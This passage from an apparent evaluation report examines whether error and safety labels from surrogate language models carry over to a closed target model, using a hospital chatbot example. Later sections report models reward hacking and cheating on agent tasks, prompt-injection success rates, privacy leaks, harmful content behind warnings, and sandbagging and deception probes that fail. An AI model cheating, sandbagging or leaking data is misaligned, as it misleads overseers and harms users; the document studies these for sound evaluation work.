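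The intervals come from the small sample and narrow as humans label more outputs. By default, each is a 75% credible interval, meaning it has a 75% probability of containing the judge's true error rate, given the human labels and a neutral starting assumption.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A second version grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group. It reduced the error by about 30% when human labels were scarce.

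Wrong bounds, however, can introduce an error that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. When 1% of outputs are failures, a small mistake in the false-positive rate distorts the result 99 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The correction formula behaves the same way. In the 10,000-prompt example, lowering the assumed specificity by one point changes the corrected risk by 1.3 points, compared with only 0.013 points for the same change in the assumed sensitivity.

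The hospital can't use this method before it gets access, because the intervals depend on human labels for the target's own outputs. It can use the limits from Chen and colleagues, but it has to get a and b from another source.

### Why surrogate data alone set no limit

A pass-or-fail test based only on R_S gives the same result whether the target is safe or dangerous. Any estimate of R_T is also the same in both cases if the hospital has no outputs from the target and assumes nothing about how the two models are related.

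For any number k from 0 to N, there is a possible target that fails on exactly k of the N prompts. The hospital would have the same data in every case, because none of the data came from the target.

The data are therefore consistent with any value of R_T from 0 to 1, the full range for a share. Using more surrogates or a perfect judge would not change this.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for language models that label something the researcher cannot observe, which here would be the target label. They show that it doesn't help for the hospital to assume only that the surrogate labels flag the target's failures at least as often as other prompts. The two rates could still be equal, in which case the flags would carry no information about the target. They also show that a method that always reports an interval, and includes the true share at least 95% of the time whatever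 the truth is, would have to report "0% to 100%" at least 90% of the time.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues had already found a similar limit for a different problem, predicting a classifier's accuracy on a new kind of data without knowing the correct labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), they proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. In one of their examples, two common assumptions fit the same data but imply different error rates, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

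The hospital can reasonably rule out a risk of 100% on the grounds that no commercial model gives dangerous advice to every patient. But its evidence for this would come from elsewhere, such as published tests of similar products, not from the surrogate's drafts.

The surrogate's drafts become useful only when outside knowledge links the two models, for example by limiting how often their labels disagree.

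### Error rates measured on a third model

The hospital could measure the error rates instead of assuming them. It would run a second open-weight model on the patient messages, have the judge label its drafts, and count how often the surrogate labels match. This would give a sensitivity and a specificity for the formula, but they would describe how well the surrogate predicts the second open-weight model. Using them for the target assumes that the surrogate predicts both models equally well, which is another form of label transfer.

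*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a similar shortcut can go badly wrong when language models act as judges. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology test questions. Language models judged the answers, and Fiedler corrected their verdicts once with error rates measured separately for each of the two models and once with a single set of error rates for both.

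In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Based on the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. After correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error, and a reader could not have told from the interval that the ranking was wrong.

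The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 when the labels carry no information and 1 when they are perfect. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. The J of 0.77 in the 10,000-prompt example magnifies mistakes only slightly, but a J of 0.2 would magnify them fivefold.

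Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before applying the same error rates to all of them, but this is not a complete safeguard. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into an apparent 8.9-point lead for Qwen. The hospital can't make even this check, because it has no labels for the target's outputs.

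Researchers sometimes state this kind of assumption openly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates at detecting similar comments in pairs of scientific reviews. It then applied those rates to pairs of human reviews, which the measurements had not included, and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

It would be better to measure the surrogate against several third models and let the estimate reflect how much the results vary. A reanalysis of a coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, did something similar. In the survey, 1.5% of the sample tested positive, and the original researchers put the infection rate between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this range to 0.3%–2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to differ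 between laboratories. The hospital could treat models the way the reanalysis treated laboratories, but it would still have to assume that the target is not unusual among the models.

### Ranking, estimating and certifying

How much these errors matter depends on the evaluator's aim. Ranking prompts to decide which to examine first is easiest. Estimating how often the target fails is harder, and certifying that a rare failure never occurs is hardest.

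The labels in the 10,000-prompt example are very useful for *ranking* prompts, with an AUC of 0.885. If the hospital gained access to the target and sent it only the 377 flagged prompts, it would find 80 of the 100 failures using less than 4% of the prompts. The hospital would need to assume only that the target fails more often on flagged prompts than on others, and it would soon find out if this were wrong.

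At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use risk scores to choose which posts to label, but never as labels. They then weight each labelled post to correct for its chance of selection, so poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. An evaluator could do the same with surrogate scores and a sample of the target's outputs.

*Estimating a rate* from surrogate labels alone requires much more knowledge. To estimate the target's 1% risk to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need to know the specificity to within about 0.4 percentage points, even if it knew the sensitivity exactly.

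It is difficult to certify that a rare failure is absent, even with full access to the target. If an evaluator tests n random prompts and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by this method would take about three billion runs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change an evaluator's mind. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A targeted attack can be far more informative than random prompts, but only if it succeeds more often against a dangerous model than against a safe one.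 Kaur shows that if an attack works equally well on both, its failure provides no evidence.

Surrogate results likewise provide no evidence about the target without an assumption linking the two models, and even knowing the surrogate's exact error rates may not be enough. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the hospital should expect 300 flags from 10,000 prompts if the target never fails, and about 308 if it fails on ten of them. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 17, so the hospital could not tell these two targets apart.

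A surrogate that flags nothing may be unable to detect the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand. An automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check detected only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, so it would have passed these conversations however bad the service was. No correction could recover the true defect rate from its result.

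To rely on a clean surrogate result, the hospital would need to know that the surrogate labels are sensitive to the failure it fears. Measuring that sensitivity requires examples of the target model failing in that way, which are harder to obtain when the failure is rarer.

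## Do labels for wrong answers carry over to another model?

Labels for wrong answers carry over fairly well from one model to another if the labeller can see the target's answers. Without those answers, a surrogate's mistakes are only a rough guide to the target's, especially when the target is the better model. Researchers use "transfer" for both situations, so it is easy to cite evidence about one in support of the other.

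Most of the encouraging evidence concerns *hallucination detectors*, programs that estimate whether an answer contains false or unsupported statements. Researchers train a detector on one model's answers, and it transfers if it still works on another model's. But applying the detector requires querying the second model for its answers, whereas a surrogate label describes only the surrogate's own answer.

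In the warfarin example, a detector would receive the target's advice to ask a pharmacist and could score it as sound, whatever the surrogate had answered. Good detector transfer therefore supports labelling the target's recorded outputs, such as drafts it wrote for another clinic, but doesn't show that the hospital can do without the target's drafts.

### Detectors that examine the target's answers

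Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations. Five open-weight models wrote long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. With these labels, they trained a probe for each model, which is a small classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that a word belongs to an invented detail.

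To test transfer, the researchers passed each model's answers through the other models and applied those models' probes. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what a probe achieved on its own model's answers. The hospital could use this method on a closed target's drafts, because the method needs only the drafts' text and the hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers.

Probes on larger models did better, but every probe did worse on answers written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller one doesn't know enough to confirm. The hospital would probably face this problem, since its target is likely to be more capable than any model it can host.

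Even without transfer, the best probes caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers at a 10% false alarm rate. If 50 of every 1,000 details in the target's drafts were invented, such a probe would catch 35 and wrongly flag 95 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The labels behind these figures also contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 mistakes in text from Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

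The probes also target invented details rather than false claims about real things. The false claim "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" names two real drugs, so a probe could easily miss it. But the same probes detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no names or dates, so they may respond to errors more generally. The hospital would have to test this on medical advice.

The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses 33 measurements of each word in an answer and no activations. The measurements include whether the word appears in the source document, whether the document supports the sentence, and how improbable the word is according to a small open model. A neural network then processes the words in order, because hallucinated words tend to occur consecutively. In Itkin's data, a word had a 90% chance of being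 hallucinated if the previous word was, and a 0.6% chance if it was not.

The data contained answers from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Itkin trained the detector on answers from five models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each model. The average AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when the training data included all six. AUC was lowest for GPT-4, at 0.781, which Itkin attributes to GPT-4's lower hallucination rate and different kinds of error. It was highest for the largest Llama 2, at 0.829, perhaps because the training data still included the two smaller Llama 2 models. All six models are now several years old.

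Changing the subject matter hurt the detector's performance more than changing the model did. When Itkin applied the detector to a different set of questions and answers, its AUC fell to 0.634. A hospital that borrowed a detector should therefore worry at least as much about whether the training data resembled patient messages as about which models produced that data.

Other detectors use the probabilities the target gave to the words it wrote and to the alternatives. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a small network called LOS-Net on these probabilities in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*. When they applied it to a new model without retraining, it transferred to some extent but did not beat simple formulas, such as the average probability of the words in the answer. After less than a minute of further training on the new model, it beat the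 best of these formulas in 15 of 18 cases. That training required answers from the new model, labeled as correct or incorrect.

LOS-Net's input includes probabilities but not the words they belong to. A model split between "big" and "small" is probably more likely to make a mistake than one split between "big" and "huge". In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) added the words to the input. They tested three open-weight models on three sets of questions, applying each detector trained on one model to the other two without retraining. The new detector beat a simple measure of the target model's confidence in 17 of 18 transfers, compared with seven for LOS-Net.

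The detector still lost much of its accuracy on other models. Averaging the published scores gives it an AUC of 0.80 on the model that supplied the training data and 0.69 on the others, compared with 0.60 for the simple confidence measure. One transfer, from a Ministral model to a Llama model, did no better than chance, and Goldshtein and colleagues could not explain why. When they changed the set of questions as well as the model, the detector was on average no better than the simple measure.

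Detectors that need only the text thus seem to transfer better than those that use the target's probabilities, possibly because a claim's truth doesn't depend on which model makes it, while the same probability may mean different things in different models. But these experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Text is also easier for the hospital to obtain, because a clinic's stored drafts are unlikely to include probabilities and some providers don't release them.

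If the hospital can get drafts that the target wrote elsewhere, a text-based detector could help physicians decide which to check first. But it raises too many false alarms to give a good count of the bad drafts.

### Do models fail on the same questions?

An evaluator who has none of the target's answers has to assume that the target and the surrogate fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, and 349 open models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

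When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but on HELM, accuracy mattered much more. Sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Some pairs were almost identical for no obvious reason. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

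This seems promising for an evaluator who wants to use a strong open-weight model as a surrogate for a strong closed one. But the 60% figure leaves out the questions that only one of the models got wrong, which are the ones where a surrogate label fails. It also counts only matching wrong answers, although the surrogate label is correct whenever both models are wrong, even if their answers differ.

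The invented example below shows how little the figure reveals. Each pair of models answers 1,000 questions.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 40 |
| Only the target wrong | 10 | 200 |
| Only the surrogate wrong | 10 | 200 |
| Both right | 880 | 500 |

In both pairs, the models give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. In pair A, the surrogate misses 100 of the 110 questions the target misses, a sensitivity of 0.91. In pair B, it misses only 100 of the target's 300, a sensitivity of 0.33. That is barely better than guessing, because the pair B surrogate misses 30% of all questions.

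Other averages from Kim and colleagues make it possible to estimate where real models fall. On HELM, two models gave the same answer to 69% of all questions, and to 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Let e be the share of questions that at least one model gets wrong. The models can disagree only on these questions, and they do so on 76% of them, so

0.76 × e = 0.31, which gives e ≈ 0.41.

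They therefore give the same wrong answer on about 10% of all questions (0.24 × 0.41). Since this is 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they are both wrong on about 16%. That leaves about 25% of questions that only one of them gets wrong.

If the two models are equally accurate, each is wrong on about 29% of questions, and the surrogate labels have a sensitivity of about 0.57 and a specificity of about 0.83. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many pairs, but they place a typical pair between A and B. The surrogate labels are clearly informative, but they are wrong for a quarter of the questions.

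A surrogate that is much weaker than the target does worse. The same regressions imply that two strong models, each one standard deviation above average, give the same answer on about 32% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For one strong and one weak model, the figure is about 20%. The hospital can therefore benefit from the tendency of accurate models to share more errors only if its surrogate is accurate too.

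Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that does count cases where only one model is wrong. They had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one was wrong, then corrected for chance. A score of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means the maximum possible. Average scores ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how similar the two models' writing was, so models shared errors only slightly more than chance would predict.

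Tieman and Markou used a file compressor to measure how similar two models' writing was. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The texts were answers to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks. Model pairs with the least similar writing had about half as many excess shared errors as pairs with the most similar writing. When they grouped the pairs by similarity in meaning instead, the number of excess shared errors barely differed between groups.

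The hospital could use this to choose a surrogate if it can send the target harmless prompts but not its patients' messages. It would collect the target's answers and pick the candidate whose writing compresses best alongside them. The association is weak, though. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors is about −0.22 after adjusting for the models' capability and similarity in meaning. This comparison could help the hospital choose between two otherwise equal candidates, but it wouldn't show that either was good enough.

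Models can also share errors that they make consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and three Claude models the same 46 difficult science questions many times and took each model's most common answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model favoured each option. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

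On the shared errors, about 85% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 78% of the Claude models' gave the same answer, so these were mostly not hesitant guesses. However, some of the errors may be faults in the test. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same option instead of the official answer.

Ding's data also show why errors made by only one model matter. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of the 46 questions, so Opus shared only about half of its errors. An evaluator who used Opus as a surrogate for GPT-4.1 would have missed the rest, even though the two models often made the same mistake when both were wrong.

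Shared errors cause a different problem when the hospital has no answer key. If it counted a recorded draft from the target as correct whenever the surrogate gave the same advice, its estimate would leave out any mistake that both models make. Ding concludes that even agreement between models from different companies does not establish that an answer is correct.

Kim and colleagues tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because errors they shared with that model counted as correct. Stronger models looked less accurate than they were, because their right answers counted as wrong when that model had made a mistake.

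### Predicting the score of a stronger model

The target will often be more accurate than any surrogate the evaluator can run. If the surrogate is wrong on 30% of questions and the target on 10%, their labels must differ on at least 20% of questions. Even if the surrogate misses every question the target misses, two-thirds of the surrogate's errors will be on questions the target answers correctly.

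The gap can be larger for dangerous skills. In CAISI's tests, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview beat GLM-5.2 by 36 percentage points on ExploitBench. If each task counts as solved or unsolved, the two models must differ on at least 36% of the tasks. An evaluator could not have learned from GLM-5.2's results alone which additional tasks Mythos Preview would solve.

Results from many earlier models might help close the gap. In *benchmark prediction*, an evaluator runs a new model on a few questions and uses earlier models' results to estimate its score on the whole test. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method could use the new model's answers to at most 50 questions.

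They first chose the targets at random from all the models, so some of the earlier models were as good as the targets. One of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It picked 50 questions at random and used a regression, fitted on earlier models, to predict the target's full score from its results on those questions. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the target's score on the 50 questions as the estimate. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, that score would miss by about 5 percentage points on average, so a 37% reduction would leave about 3 points. More sophisticated ways of choosing the 50 questions improved the estimates little.

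Then they made the best models the targets and trained the methods only on weaker ones. Most methods no longer beat the simple score. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, a regression trained on models below 80% accuracy still worked for similar models but was much less accurate for better ones. In general, the methods worked best when the target's answers resembled those of the earlier models.

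This is because, if every earlier model scored below 80%, the regression has no examples of how a better model's results on the 50 questions relate to its full score. And if all the earlier models got a question wrong, their results on it contain no information about whether a better model would get it right.

One method kept an advantage for stronger targets. It starts from the target's own results on the 50 questions and uses the earlier models only to adjust them. The gain was modest and shrank as the targets improved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction fails on new models whose abilities are unknown, where evaluators need it most.

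All 11 methods had the target's answers to some of the test questions, which the hospital lacks. If the target is stronger than the models the hospital can run, the hospital would probably learn more from 50 of the target's drafts than from thousands of surrogate labels.

A more recent paper is more optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Two numbers per model turned out to explain most of the variation. Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps with a formula that is roughly

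ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂,

where p is the model's score as a share, a₁ and a₂ describe the model, and b₁ and b₂ describe the benchmark. The known scores determine these numbers, which then give the missing scores.

When some of the known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. For 27 newly released models, its median error was 4.83 points using only data from before each release and five of the new model's scores, so newness alone added little error.

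This contradicts Zhang and colleagues less than it first seems to. A newly released model need not be stronger than all earlier ones, and BenchPress had five full benchmark scores instead of 50 answers. The two papers also set different standards. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a method beats a small random sample of the target's answers. For a model with 70% accuracy, a sample of about 40 random questions from the benchmark would give about the same median error of 4.83 points.

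Zeng and Papailiopoulos also studied when a prediction deserves trust. It is more reliable when:

- the data contain many scores for the target model and for the benchmark;
- similar models and similar benchmarks are available for comparison;
- the models in the data are recent;
- several prediction methods give similar results.

BenchPress combines these signs into a 90% prediction interval and a probability that the prediction is trustworthy. According to the paper, the public scores come from different test set-ups, which can shift a result by more than 5 points. BenchPress therefore predicts what a typical public report would show, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

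The hospital could adapt this idea without sending anything to the target. It would run several open-weight models on its messages, treat each model's share of safe drafts as its score on a new benchmark, and predict the target's score from its public benchmark results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with results from at least eight models, so the hospital would need about that many. Unlike a single surrogate, this method could give different estimates for different products. In tests on public benchmarks, BenchPress ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly, ignoring mistakes between models less than five points apart.

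This would be a hard case by BenchPress's own criteria, however, because few public benchmarks resemble a hospital's messages and the strongest closed models would have no close peers among the models the hospital had run. The error could also be as large as the risk. The safest chatbot that Gu and colleagues tested had an unsafe share of 5%, so an error of nearly 5 points could make it look either almost harmless or almost twice as dangerous. Errors may be smaller for scores close to 0% or 100%, but the hospital would need some of the target's drafts to find out.

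## Do labels for unsafe behaviour carry over?

Labels for unsafe behaviour usually carry over less well than labels for wrong answers, because each developer decides how its model should respond to a harmful request. Two models from the same company can make about the same number of factual mistakes, while one gives unsafe replies ten times as often as the other. Labels carry over better for failures that nearly all models share.

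### Why refusals differ more than facts

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers take much of this text from the same public sources, so their models tend to pick up the same facts and misconceptions. Developers also agree that a good factual answer is a true one.

Refusals come mostly from later training, in which a developer rewards some replies and discourages others. Developers have no common standard for which replies to reward, so they may disagree about whether a model should explain how a poison works. Cai and colleagues' draft-model experiment showed signs of such differences, since the same small models shared far more unsafe answers about violence with Llama-3 and Phi-3 than with Qwen1.5.

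In the warfarin example, the hospital's risk depends on both what the model knows and how it behaves. If one model's training data contained little about the danger of combining warfarin with ibuprofen, another model's data may have the same gap. But whether a model answers the question itself or sends the patient to a pharmacist depends largely on how its developer trained it to handle medical questions.

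The same later training can affect two models differently. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes training two families of open-weight models on examples of reward hacking in coding problems. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The GPT-OSS models readily went on to cheat in ways that weren't in their training examples, while the Qwen 3 models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. A hospital therefore couldn't count on reproducing a target model's behaviour by applying its developer's methods to another model. A copy trained on the target's answers may not inherit its refusals either.

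### Siblings and harmful requests

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested the same models for unsafe replies and for wrong answers. For the safety test, one language model wrote new harmful requests based on recorded incidents involving AI, and another judged the replies. A refusal counted as safe. The factual test used questions with answers in Wikipedia and did not penalise models for declining to answer.

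The table shows what would happen if an older, smaller or open-weight model stood in for a sibling.

| Surrogate | Target | Unsafe replies: surrogate / target | Wrong answers: surrogate / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% / 14.5% | 53.6% / 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 32.0% / 3.1% | 9.0% / 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 0.6% / 3.1% | 10.9% / 7.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | Claude 4.5 | 0.7% / 6.8% | 9.1% / 8.2% |

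An evaluator who used the small Gemma model in place of the large one would report less than half the true rate of unsafe replies. The surrogate labels could identify at most 43% of the large model's unsafe replies (6.2 / 14.5), even if every request that drew an unsafe reply from the small model also drew one from the large model. Using the large model in place of the small one would give an estimate more than twice the true rate. The safety test has 1,768 requests, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a separate set of attacks, Deniz and colleagues found that the larger model would open with an ethical warning and then provide the harmful content in full.

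The Gemma pair is also an exception to the pattern, because the two models differ much more in wrong answers than in unsafe replies. A model with one billion parameters can store far fewer facts than one with 27 billion. The other three pairs fit the pattern. For example, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies about ten times as often as GPT-5, but wrong answers only slightly more often.

No single adjustment for a model's age would fix these errors, because OpenAI's newer model was safer than its older one and Anthropic's was less safe. A close match on factual questions doesn't help much either. Of the open models, Llama 3.3 best matched GPT-4o on the BoolQ reading test, but it gave unsafe replies to 48.3% of the harmful requests, 16 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

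If the smallest Gemma is left out, the rate of wrong answers varied by only 7 points across the models, while the rate of unsafe replies varied by almost 48. Part of the spread in unsafe replies arose because Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts that the models responded to differently, so the rates don't describe harmful requests in general. However, they selected the factual questions by the same criteria, and the models differed much less on those.

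The pattern is reversed on older tests with fixed questions. Safety scores in the main comparison spanned only about 14 points and factual scores about 26, again excluding the smallest Gemma. The fixed safety tests are public and most models score above 90% on them, so there is little room for scores to differ. Patients' messages are private, so in this respect they are more like the new prompts.

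High scores on public tests can also mislead an evaluator who is choosing a surrogate. Gemini 3 and the small Gemma model scored almost the same for safety on the fixed tests (93.1% and 93.3%), but on the new requests Gemini 3 gave unsafe replies 44.5% of the time and the small Gemma model 6.2%.

One reason is that the fixed score averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. A model that often refuses produces little text for the language tests to assess. Deniz and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if every pair is in opposite order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The full fixed score had a τ of −0.016 with the new safety test. Using only the seven refusal tests raised it to 0.670, which means about 84% of pairs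 were in the same order. A hospital that chooses a surrogate by its public scores should therefore look at separate results for the behaviour it cares about.

### Agents that cheat

Sibling models can differ even more when they work as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

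If 3.8 Flash stood in for Neon, the estimated cheating rate would be about 55 percentage points too high, and Neon would cheat in at most one of every eight runs that the surrogate labels flagged. If Neon stood in for 3.8 Flash, the estimate would be about 55 points too low, and the labels would miss at least seven of every eight runs in which Flash cheated.

Some siblings have much closer rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, so either would have given a good estimate of the other's rate. But an evaluator could not have known this from the names, because Hydrogen and Neon are also from the same generation, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

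Models from different developers also differ on other tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok had the highest at 78%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a much smaller range across 13 models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the rates also varied sharply with the style of later training.

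Cheating rates depend on the tasks as well as the model. Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench but only 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. A published rate, even for the right model, could therefore be wrong for the hospital's own tasks.

The hospital's surrogate will probably be an open-weight model. Gray Swan found such models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One form of manipulation is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message the model has to process. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

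An open surrogate could thus make a closed target look far more vulnerable than it is, and the hospital might reject a suitable product. But the hospital can't assume the error is always in this direction, because in SSP-Bench the open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the fewest unsafe replies of any model tested.

### Failures that most models share

Privacy tests show that some unsafe behaviour carries over. Deniz and colleagues gave models legal and medical documents containing invented personal details, then tried to get the models to reveal them. When asked to rewrite a patient's record in their own words, the models revealed the protected details 93.9% of the time on average, probably because rewriting looks like a harmless language task.

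If two models each fail on 93.9% of prompts, their labels must match on at least 87.8% of them, because their successes cover at most 12.2%. For this task, even an unrelated surrogate's labels would give the hospital reasonable warning of a typical target's failures.

When prompts asked for the same kind of information in the form of a database query, the average leak rate was only 14.9%. GPT-5 revealed nothing in response to these queries, but leaked details in 93.4% of the rewriting tasks. A single privacy score would hide this difference, so the hospital should compare the models on each task separately.

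High agreement is also of limited use when almost every label is positive. A surrogate can then show the hospital that the task is risky in general, but can do little to identify the safer prompts. It would also give a false alarm if the developer had trained the target model specifically to protect patient records.

### Detectors trained on another model's outputs

If the hospital obtains some of the target's stored drafts, it could train a detector to find unsafe ones. But serious failures are rare, so it may have too few unsafe drafts to train on. It could add *off-policy data*, which are outputs from another model or examples written for training. The target's own outputs are *on-policy data*.

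Kirch and colleagues tested this substitution in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025). They trained probes to recognise eight behaviours, varied how they obtained the training responses, and measured how well each probe worked on new responses. The method made a large difference for some behaviours and a small one for others.

The rarest behaviours are the hardest to check, because there are few natural examples. Kirch and colleagues found an indirect sign of success. If a probe trained on off-policy data worked when the model had an incentive to show a behaviour, it also tended to work on the model's natural responses. They therefore predicted that probes for deception and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) may fail in real monitoring. They extrapolated this from other behaviours, so deception probes might do better or worse in practice.

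Changing the subject matter hurt probe performance more than changing the source of the responses did, and deception probes were hurt most. So if the hospital has no suitable examples from the target, it should use another model's replies to patient messages rather than the target's replies on an unrelated subject. Itkin's hallucination detector also lost more accuracy on a new set of questions than on a new model.

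Deception probes can fail badly even when they are trained and tested on the same model. In small open-weight models, a probe trained on deceptive role-play can rank honest test answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. The probe may have learned the format of its training examples, such as free conversation, instead of deception. Reversing its scores would help on that test, but an evaluator would need labelled examples to know that the scores should be reversed.

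These experiments used probes on the examined model's activations, which the hospital can't get from a closed target. A detector that reads only the text may behave differently. Before relying on one, the hospital should have physicians label some of the target's drafts and check how many of the dangerous drafts the detector finds.

### Cheap tests that rank models well

Safety looks more predictable in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025). The study aimed to estimate, with less computation, how well a model would resist a determined attacker. Its full test used six automated attack methods on 33 open-weight models. For each of 300 harmful requests, the methods produced 727 prompts, and the attack succeeded if any of them drew a harmful reply. This took about 29 minutes of computing per request on a powerful processor.

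The simplest of the low-compute tests sent each harmful request once, undisguised, which took about a second. Across six model families, its ranking closely matched that of the full attack, with a rank correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall's τ of 0.83, which means about 92% of pairs were in the same order. The low-compute tests also reached a linear correlation of 0.87 with the full attack. Attacks on the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model gave a better linear fit than plain requests, but they require the model's weights.

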